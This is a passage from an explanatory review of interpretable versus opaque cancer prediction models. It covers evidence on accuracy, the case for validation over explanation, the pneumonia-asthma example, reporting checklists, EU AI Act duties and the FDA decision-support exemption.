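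This is good evidence that logistic regression is competitive, but it is not always readable. The typical study considered 19 predictors, which is a lot to keep in mind at once. Single decision trees, which are often easier to follow, did worse than the other machine-learning methods throughout. For trees, then, there is some support for the belief that more readable models are less accurate. Rudin attributes this to the standard tree algorithms, which do not search for the best small tree. But Rudin also mentions a company whose optimised trees often did no better than a method from 1984.

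The evidence is also old. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used networks with only one hidden layer. A more recent viewpoint, *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, still finds the gains from machine learning inconsistent on tables of clinical measurements. The gains depend on factors such as the number of patients, the number of inputs and whether risk rises in a roughly straight line with each input. It concludes that better data are more likely to improve predictions than more complex models are.

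Logistic regression also did about as well as a random forest in a recent colon cancer study and a neural network in a recent multiple myeloma study, both described earlier. However, unfair comparisons remain a problem. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* rated three of the 12 studies it reviewed as having a high risk of bias, and in all three the machine-learning model and the regression used different inputs.

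#### Simple inputs and simple models

A large study in *Nature Medicine*, reported in September 2026, is less directly relevant to this dispute than some coverage implies. The I3LUNG project predicted response and survival using data on 2,396 patients with advanced lung cancer who were treated with immunotherapy at centres in six countries. UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.77 for a model using clinical and blood data, and 0.88 for one that also used scans and digital tissue slides.

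Yesil (2026) reports in *Simple AI beats complex models in lung cancer* that the extra data's early benefit did not carry over to the independent test set or to external validation, where AUCs were only 0.55 to 0.72. The 0.88 probably comes from that early stage, when models tend to look better than they are, so the two figures probably overstate how much the extra data helped.

"Simple" in Yesil's title refers to the inputs, and the study compared different sets of data. If clinical and blood data are enough, a readable model becomes possible, because a doctor knows what each input means. Neither account compares a readable model with an opaque one, so they don't show whether it would predict as well.

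*Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction* (2025), by contrast, found that extra data help. It analysed 317 patients with the same disease and included gene activity among the inputs. Because the group was so small, the benefit needs confirming elsewhere, as the results from I3LUNG show.

#### Images and genes

For images, unconstrained networks work better than regression. One pixel's brightness has no clinical meaning, so a regression on raw pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. The realistic alternative to an unconstrained network is one with a constrained structure, such as a concept bottleneck. Chen and colleagues found 41 imaging studies that compared a transparent system with an opaque one. Thirty-six reported that the transparent system performed better, and five reported similar performance.

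Transparency probably reduced accuracy in some cases. In the breast cancer studies described earlier, AsymMirai did significantly worse than Mirai, and a bottleneck slightly lowered the AUC on ultrasound. Researchers may not publish designs that perform badly, or may compare a carefully tuned new system with a weak older one. Many of the "transparent" systems also relied on attention maps or similar methods, which do not make a network readable.

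Some image predictions are also hard to explain because no clinical vocabulary exists for the patterns behind them. Radiologists have standard terms for the shape and margin of a breast mass, and a network can learn to use them. But Chen and colleagues point out that other predictions, including some made from tissue slides, depend on patterns that nobody yet understands.

Gene data raise a different problem, because every input has a name but there are thousands of them. Bektaş and Gönen want all medical models to be interpretable by design, yet they concede that simple scores and rules may not be accurate enough for complex data. One compromise they favour measures how similar two patients are in each group of related genes, then combines the results:

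K = β₁K₁ + β₂K₂ + …

Each K on the right is the similarity between two patients in one group of genes, and each β is a weight that the model learns. Suppose the model gives immune genes a weight of 0.8 and growth genes a weight of 0.2. If two patients have a similarity of 0.9 in immune genes and 0.2 in growth genes, their overall similarity is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76. A doctor can see from the weights that the model relies mostly on immune genes, but not how it compares patients within that group. According to Bektaş and Gönen, a model of this kind predicted tumour volume at least as well as a random forest while using far fewer genes.

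#### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin offers a general reason to expect accurate, readable models to be common. When data is limited, many different models fit it about equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This doesn't prove that a simple model exists, and one that does may be hard to find.

If many models fit the data equally well, several readable ones may base their predictions on different factors, as Bensmail found with gene panels. A doctor who understands exactly how one of these models works should therefore not assume that the factors it uses are the ones that matter in the disease.

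Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Much larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. A study that trains several models once on a fixed dataset cannot show this benefit.

Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. For many cancer studies this would take little extra work, since 36 of the 62 papers from 2019 had already developed more than one model.

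### The case for validating instead of explaining

Some researchers defend the absence of explanations on principle. London (*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, 2019), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2021), and McCoy, Brenna and colleagues (*Believing in Black Boxes*, 2022) all argue that careful testing matters more than explanation. Their overlapping arguments together rest on five premises.

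Doctors already use some treatments that nobody can fully explain, because studies show that they help. London gives the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose action in mood disorders is still unclear. Comparing models with these drugs is fair, but it sets a high standard. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, whereas most validation studies check only whether a model's predictions come true. A model's inputs also depend on local scanners, laboratories and record-keeping, while a tablet is the same in every hospital.

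Convincing explanations can be wrong. London warns that medical theories are often incomplete and that treatments based on them have failed. In a well-known example from oncology, many women with breast cancer in the 1990s received very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant to restore their bone marrow. Doctors expected higher doses to kill more of the cancer, but randomised trials found little or no improvement in survival. This premise is probably the strongest of the five, and it also applies to a SHAP chart that matches what an oncologist expects.

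McCoy and colleagues note that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour without being able to list every feature they relied on. But a colleague can ask the radiologist to look again at a particular shadow, or to consider a fact about the patient that was not in the referral, which most prediction models do not allow.

Current methods do not reliably explain individual predictions. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that doctors must guess what mattered about the area a heat map highlights, and that people tend to assume the model used something sensible. The evidence on heat maps and SHAP in earlier sections largely supports them. Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations but recommends building readable models, while Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating opaque ones thoroughly. Rudin's advice is better when an accurate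 readable model is available, which is often the case for tables of clinical data. Such a model is often unavailable for images, so thorough validation is the better option there.

Explanation is valuable only as a means to other things, such as performance and trust. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on better ways of testing models that nobody can explain. If a model has performed well in rigorous tests, demanding an explanation as well could deprive patients of a useful tool.

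This reasoning can justify leaving explanations out of a well-tested model, but few published cancer models are well tested. In the 2019 papers, reviewers judged 128 of the 152 models (84%) to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of small samples and poor analysis. They rated only one of 37 validations on separate patients as low risk. Good validation therefore cannot justify the lack of explanations in most of these studies. Chen and colleagues also call the choice between validation and transparency artificial, because researchers can provide both.

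### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known counterexample to the case for validation is an error that ordinary validation would not have caught, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

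Another method, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that having asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

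Validation would have missed the problem, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 15% would die if sent home. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients. Researchers then test it at ten other hospitals that also give them intensive care, and 5% die at each, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. Once hospitals start using it to send patients with asthma home, 15% of those patients die.

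Validation works better when an error depends on something that varies between hospitals. One network relied on the word "portable" printed on some X-rays, which identified the type of machine. The researchers who built it noticed the fault, although Rudin cites it as one that would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. Testing at hospitals with different machines can expose a shortcut like that because accuracy falls, but it can't expose the asthma error if every hospital treats asthma the same way.

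Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on pneumonia data. It calculates the log-odds of death as:

β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of inputs. Doctors can look at every curve and map. The model again found a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with heart disease. A developer could correct or remove such a term. The model's AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, so readability did not reduce accuracy.

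The case supports inspecting a model before using it, but it does not prove that the model must be readable. A SHAP chart for the neural network might also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise that the result is dangerous. Removing the asthma term might not be enough, because another input, such as inhaler use, could carry the same information. Supporters of validation can answer that a trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions would have revealed the error, although some patients might have died first.

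Cancer models can contain the same kind of error, and the use of chemotherapy cycles in the model by Wei and colleagues may be an example. An oncologist who can see that more cycles lower the predicted risk can question why. A good AUC at a second hospital would not reveal the error, because patients there also stop treatment early when they relapse or are too frail to continue.

### Patients who do not fit the model

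Validation shows how well a model works on average, but a doctor has to decide whether it applies to one patient. Rudin argues that opaque models make this difficult when the doctor knows something that is not in the data. The COMPAS score for risk of reoffending, for example, does not account for how serious the current crime is. A judge who does not know this cannot combine the score sensibly with the facts of the case.

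Suppose the invented patient with colon cancer had a tumour that broke through the wall of the bowel before surgery, which makes recurrence more likely. Her oncologist has a predicted risk of 37% and wants to know whether to raise it. If the model is a regression with ten named inputs and perforation is not among them, the oncologist should probably raise the risk, unless another input already reflects the perforation. If a network also analysed her CT scan, it may or may not have picked up signs of the perforation, so the oncologist could count the perforation twice by raising the risk or ignore it by leaving the risk unchanged.

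A list of inputs would settle some of these questions even if the model were opaque. It would not show the oncologist how much weight each input has, or whether two of them interact. For models that use scans, the only entry would be "CT scan".

Readable models also make mistakes in data entry easier to find. A doctor who sees that a mistyped blood result has added 20 points to a patient's score can correct it at once. If 1% of entries contain an error, about 73% of patients will have at least one error in a model that needs 130 entries, compared with about 15% in a model that needs 16, such as the one by Wei and colleagues.

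However, doctors do not always judge exceptions well. In the experiments described in the previous section, they often accepted wrong advice even when it came with an explanation, and sometimes rejected correct advice. A doctor who understands how a model works can spot exceptions, but an oncologist who overrides a well-calibrated model too often will make worse predictions than the model alone.

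## What journals and regulators require

An oncologist deciding whether a model applies to her patient needs to know what goes into it, when to use it and how well it works. Whether anyone has to tell her depends on whether the model is only published or is sold for use on patients. For a model that exists only in a published paper, the main rules are reporting checklists, which are not law and depend on journals to enforce them. If a company sells the model for use on patients, medical device law applies. The European Union added further duties in its 2024 AI Act.

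Most models stay in the first group. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that researchers publish thousands of medical prediction models every year. By contrast, Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review that found a little over 900 AI-enabled devices across all of medicine with marketing approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The FDA likewise regulates products rather than papers. A web calculator may or may not be covered, depending on whether its makers offer it for decisions about patients.

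### What the checklists ask for

*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out TRIPOD, the main checklist for papers on prediction models. One of its 22 items is to present the full model, including every regression coefficient, so that a reader can calculate a prediction. The next is to explain how to use the model. Printing a whole regression also makes it interpretable, because the reader can see every weight, but a random forest has no coefficients to print.

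TRIPOD+AI replaced this checklist in 2024 and covers both regression and machine learning. One of its items asks for enough detail to make predictions for new patients, as a formula, code, a software object or an application programming interface (API). An API lets a user send a patient's data to a model on someone else's computer and get a prediction back, so a research team can satisfy the item without letting anyone see inside the model. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), authors who cannot release a model, for example for commercial reasons, should report this and give any conditions for access.

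Several other items would help a doctor use the output. Authors should state:

- who should use the model, and at what point in a patient's care
- whether it returns a probability or a class, and how they chose any cut-offs
- what to do if an input is missing or of poor quality
- what expertise the user needs

According to the expanded checklist, inputs should also be available by the time a doctor needs the prediction. The colon cancer model by Wei and colleagues would not meet this standard just after surgery, because it needs the number of chemotherapy cycles.

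None of the 52 sub-items in the TRIPOD+AI checklist calls for an explanation of how a model reaches its predictions. The closest are requests to justify the type of model and define its inputs. Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum for reporting and do not prescribe how to build a model. They did not consider large language models when they developed the checklist.

#### Images and live use

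CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, goes a little further. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated it from 42 items to 44 in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. One item covers methods for explaining the model, such as heat maps. This requirement is still modest, because authors can describe how they made a heat map without showing that it is faithful to the model or that radiologists understand it. Researchers do not always meet it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging, found explainability methods in only one of the studies it scored.

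Another checklist, CREMLS, has a section on explainability. Most of the 45 recent cancer papers described in the section on prevalence met its explainability criteria by reporting their models' most important inputs.

DECIDE-AI applies later, when doctors first use a system on a small scale and its advice affects real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones, developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the opening items, under which authors describe the intended users, how the system fits into care and what effect it should have on patients. The guideline also covers safety and human factors, meaning how a system affects its users' work and how they affect its performance.

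The experts considered an item on whether users can interpret the output but left it out because, according to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, a system's clinical value may not depend on its interpretability. They also left out users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. The reason for omitting interpretability resembles the argument for validating models instead of explaining them. It is more defensible here because DECIDE-AI at least requires a study with real users, a stage very few cancer models reach.

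For larger trials, researchers can use CONSORT-AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it covers how people interact with the system, what skills they need and what happened when the system was wrong. The review argues that radiotherapy researchers should record from the start how clinicians review and override a model's advice, even before establishing the model's accuracy.

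### How closely researchers follow them

Dhiman and colleagues scored 62 cancer papers from 2019 against the original TRIPOD checklist. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* and *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored imaging papers against CLAIM.

| Papers | Checklist | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| 62 on patients' outcomes, without images | TRIPOD | 41% (range 10% to 67%) |
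| 138 on MRI scans of glioma, a brain tumour | CLAIM | 20 of 42 items (48%) |
| 325 on scans of soft-tissue and bone tumours | CLAIM, methods section only | 19.8 of 38 points (52%) |

Only 12 of the 62 papers from 2019 reported at least half of the applicable TRIPOD items. Papers that also tested their model on separate patients reported a median of 49% of these items, compared with 38% for the rest.

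These scores somewhat understate what the papers reported, because a paper usually gets credit for an item only if it covers every part. For example, a title must include the type of study, the patients, the outcome and the fact that the study concerns prediction. Five of the 62 titles did so, and no abstract was complete. The more serious omission was that only two papers presented a full model, although many of the models were logistic regressions, which can often be written in a few lines.

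Newer papers may be better, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Reviewers who applied TRIPOD+AI to 45 cancer papers from 2024 and early 2025 found that all defined their inputs and outcomes precisely, but 93% gave no details of access to the analysis code, 98% did not indicate where to find a study protocol, and 91% did not specify how much users would have to do or know. Many of the researchers probably began their studies before the checklist came out in April 2024.

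The reviewers may also have been lenient. They found that the papers consistently documented how many patients entered and left each study, which 89% of the 2019 papers failed to do. They rated 89% of the papers as having a low risk of bias overall, but only 22 of the 45 (49%) had a low rating in all four areas assessed. Under the assessment tool's usual rules, a study needs a low rating in every area to get a low rating overall.

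#### Whether a journal's requirement helps

Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared papers from seven leading medical journals before and after TRIPOD appeared. The papers reported an average of 74% of items before and 76% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reporting improved for 16 items and got worse for 17. The share of relevant studies that presented the full model, which matters for readability, rose from 27% to 42%.

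Papers in journals that required authors to follow the checklist were no more complete than papers in journals that did not. This is weaker evidence against such requirements than it seems, because the comparison included only 38 papers and the researchers classified journals by the policies in force when they wrote the analysis. Some papers may have appeared before their journal introduced the requirement. Still, a requirement is unlikely to achieve much if editors do not check that authors follow it.

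Authors' claims to have followed a checklist are not always reliable. ESR's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review by Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli of papers that cited the CLAIM checklist. In 70 of these papers (59%), the authors said they had followed it but provided no proof. When the reviewers checked authors' claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

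### What the EU AI Act requires of a product

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, these include AI-based medical devices that need assessment by an outside body before sale. European device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most cancer models sold to hospitals would qualify. Three articles bear on explanation:

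| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The company that supplies the system | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | The same company | A person can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 86 | The organisation that uses the system | People affected by certain decisions can get an explanation |

Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret" its output. Deployers are people or organisations that use the system professionally, such as hospitals. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and input data. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. The article therefore does not require every company to build an explanation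 into its product.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to recognise automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and disregard the output when necessary. The experiments with doctors described earlier suggest that these sensible aims are hard to achieve, even when the software provides explanations.

Article 86 does not cover most cancer software, although it sounds like the strongest of the three for patients. It applies to systems on a separate list in the Act, which includes software for emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. A tumour classifier is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. Even where the article applies, the person can ask only about the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision, not how the model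 calculated its output.

#### A usable output from an unreadable model

A company can go a long way towards meeting Article 13 without making its model readable. In an invented example, a neural network analyses a CT scan taken before colon cancer surgery and returns "37% risk of recurrence within three years". In the instructions, the company states that the product is for adults with stage III disease and lists compatible scanners. It reports that the cancer returned in 36% of 1,000 test patients with predicted risks between 35% and 39%. It also warns that the network overestimates risk in patients with metal hip implants, and tells doctors to disregard the result for them.

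A doctor can interpret this output because she knows which event it refers to, over what period, how often similar predictions came true and when not to rely on them. The company would have a good case that it had met its duty under Article 13, although regulators could still ask for more. The product would not comply with a law that required a readable model, because the network has 12 million weights and neither the doctor nor the company can trace how it produced the 37% figure.

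A readable model can still be unusable. Suppose a paper prints a decision tree that first splits patients by whether a blood marker is "high", but gives no cut-off. A doctor can follow the tree's logic but cannot apply it to a patient. A duty to make output usable would expose this fault, so it is worth having even though it requires much less insight into the model.

#### When the duties begin

Under the 2024 Act, Articles 13 and 14 were to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, as part of a revision of device law, it proposed that the two articles would not apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law.

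The European Parliament and the Council had to agree to both proposals and could amend them. A company planning a product should therefore take its dates from the current consolidated Act, not from the 2024 timetable. Existing device law applies in the meantime.

### The American test of independent review

US law comes closer to rewarding readability. Since 2016 it has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains the exclusion in guidance that it last revised in January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

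1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

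For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that companies describe the software's purpose, its inputs, the logic of its algorithm in plain language, and the data and studies behind it. Software that matches a patient's stage and test results to a treatment guideline, and shows the relevant passage, is likely to meet this condition. A random forest is less likely to. A company can explain in plain language that it averages 500 decision trees, but an oncologist would still not know from this why it recommends chemotherapy for a particular patient.

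Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The law offers an exemption from the device rules to software whose basis doctors can review. Software that fails this test is a device, and the company will often need FDA authorisation to sell it. A company can still sell an opaque model if it satisfies the device rules.

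That incentive does not apply to software that analyses a CT scan, mammogram or digital tissue slide to help diagnose or treat cancer, because such software fails the first condition however well it explains its output. A prototype network that shows a radiologist every comparison behind its score is a device, and so is a CNN that returns only "malignant". A model that uses measurements a radiologist has typed in could pass the first condition because the radiologist has already analysed the image.

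Marketing approval does not guarantee that anyone has tested how doctors use an imaging model. About three quarters of the AI-enabled devices in the review cited by Fotopoulos and colleagues were for radiology. The review reports prospective testing for 33 of 717 devices (5%) and testing with a human in the loop for 56 (8%).
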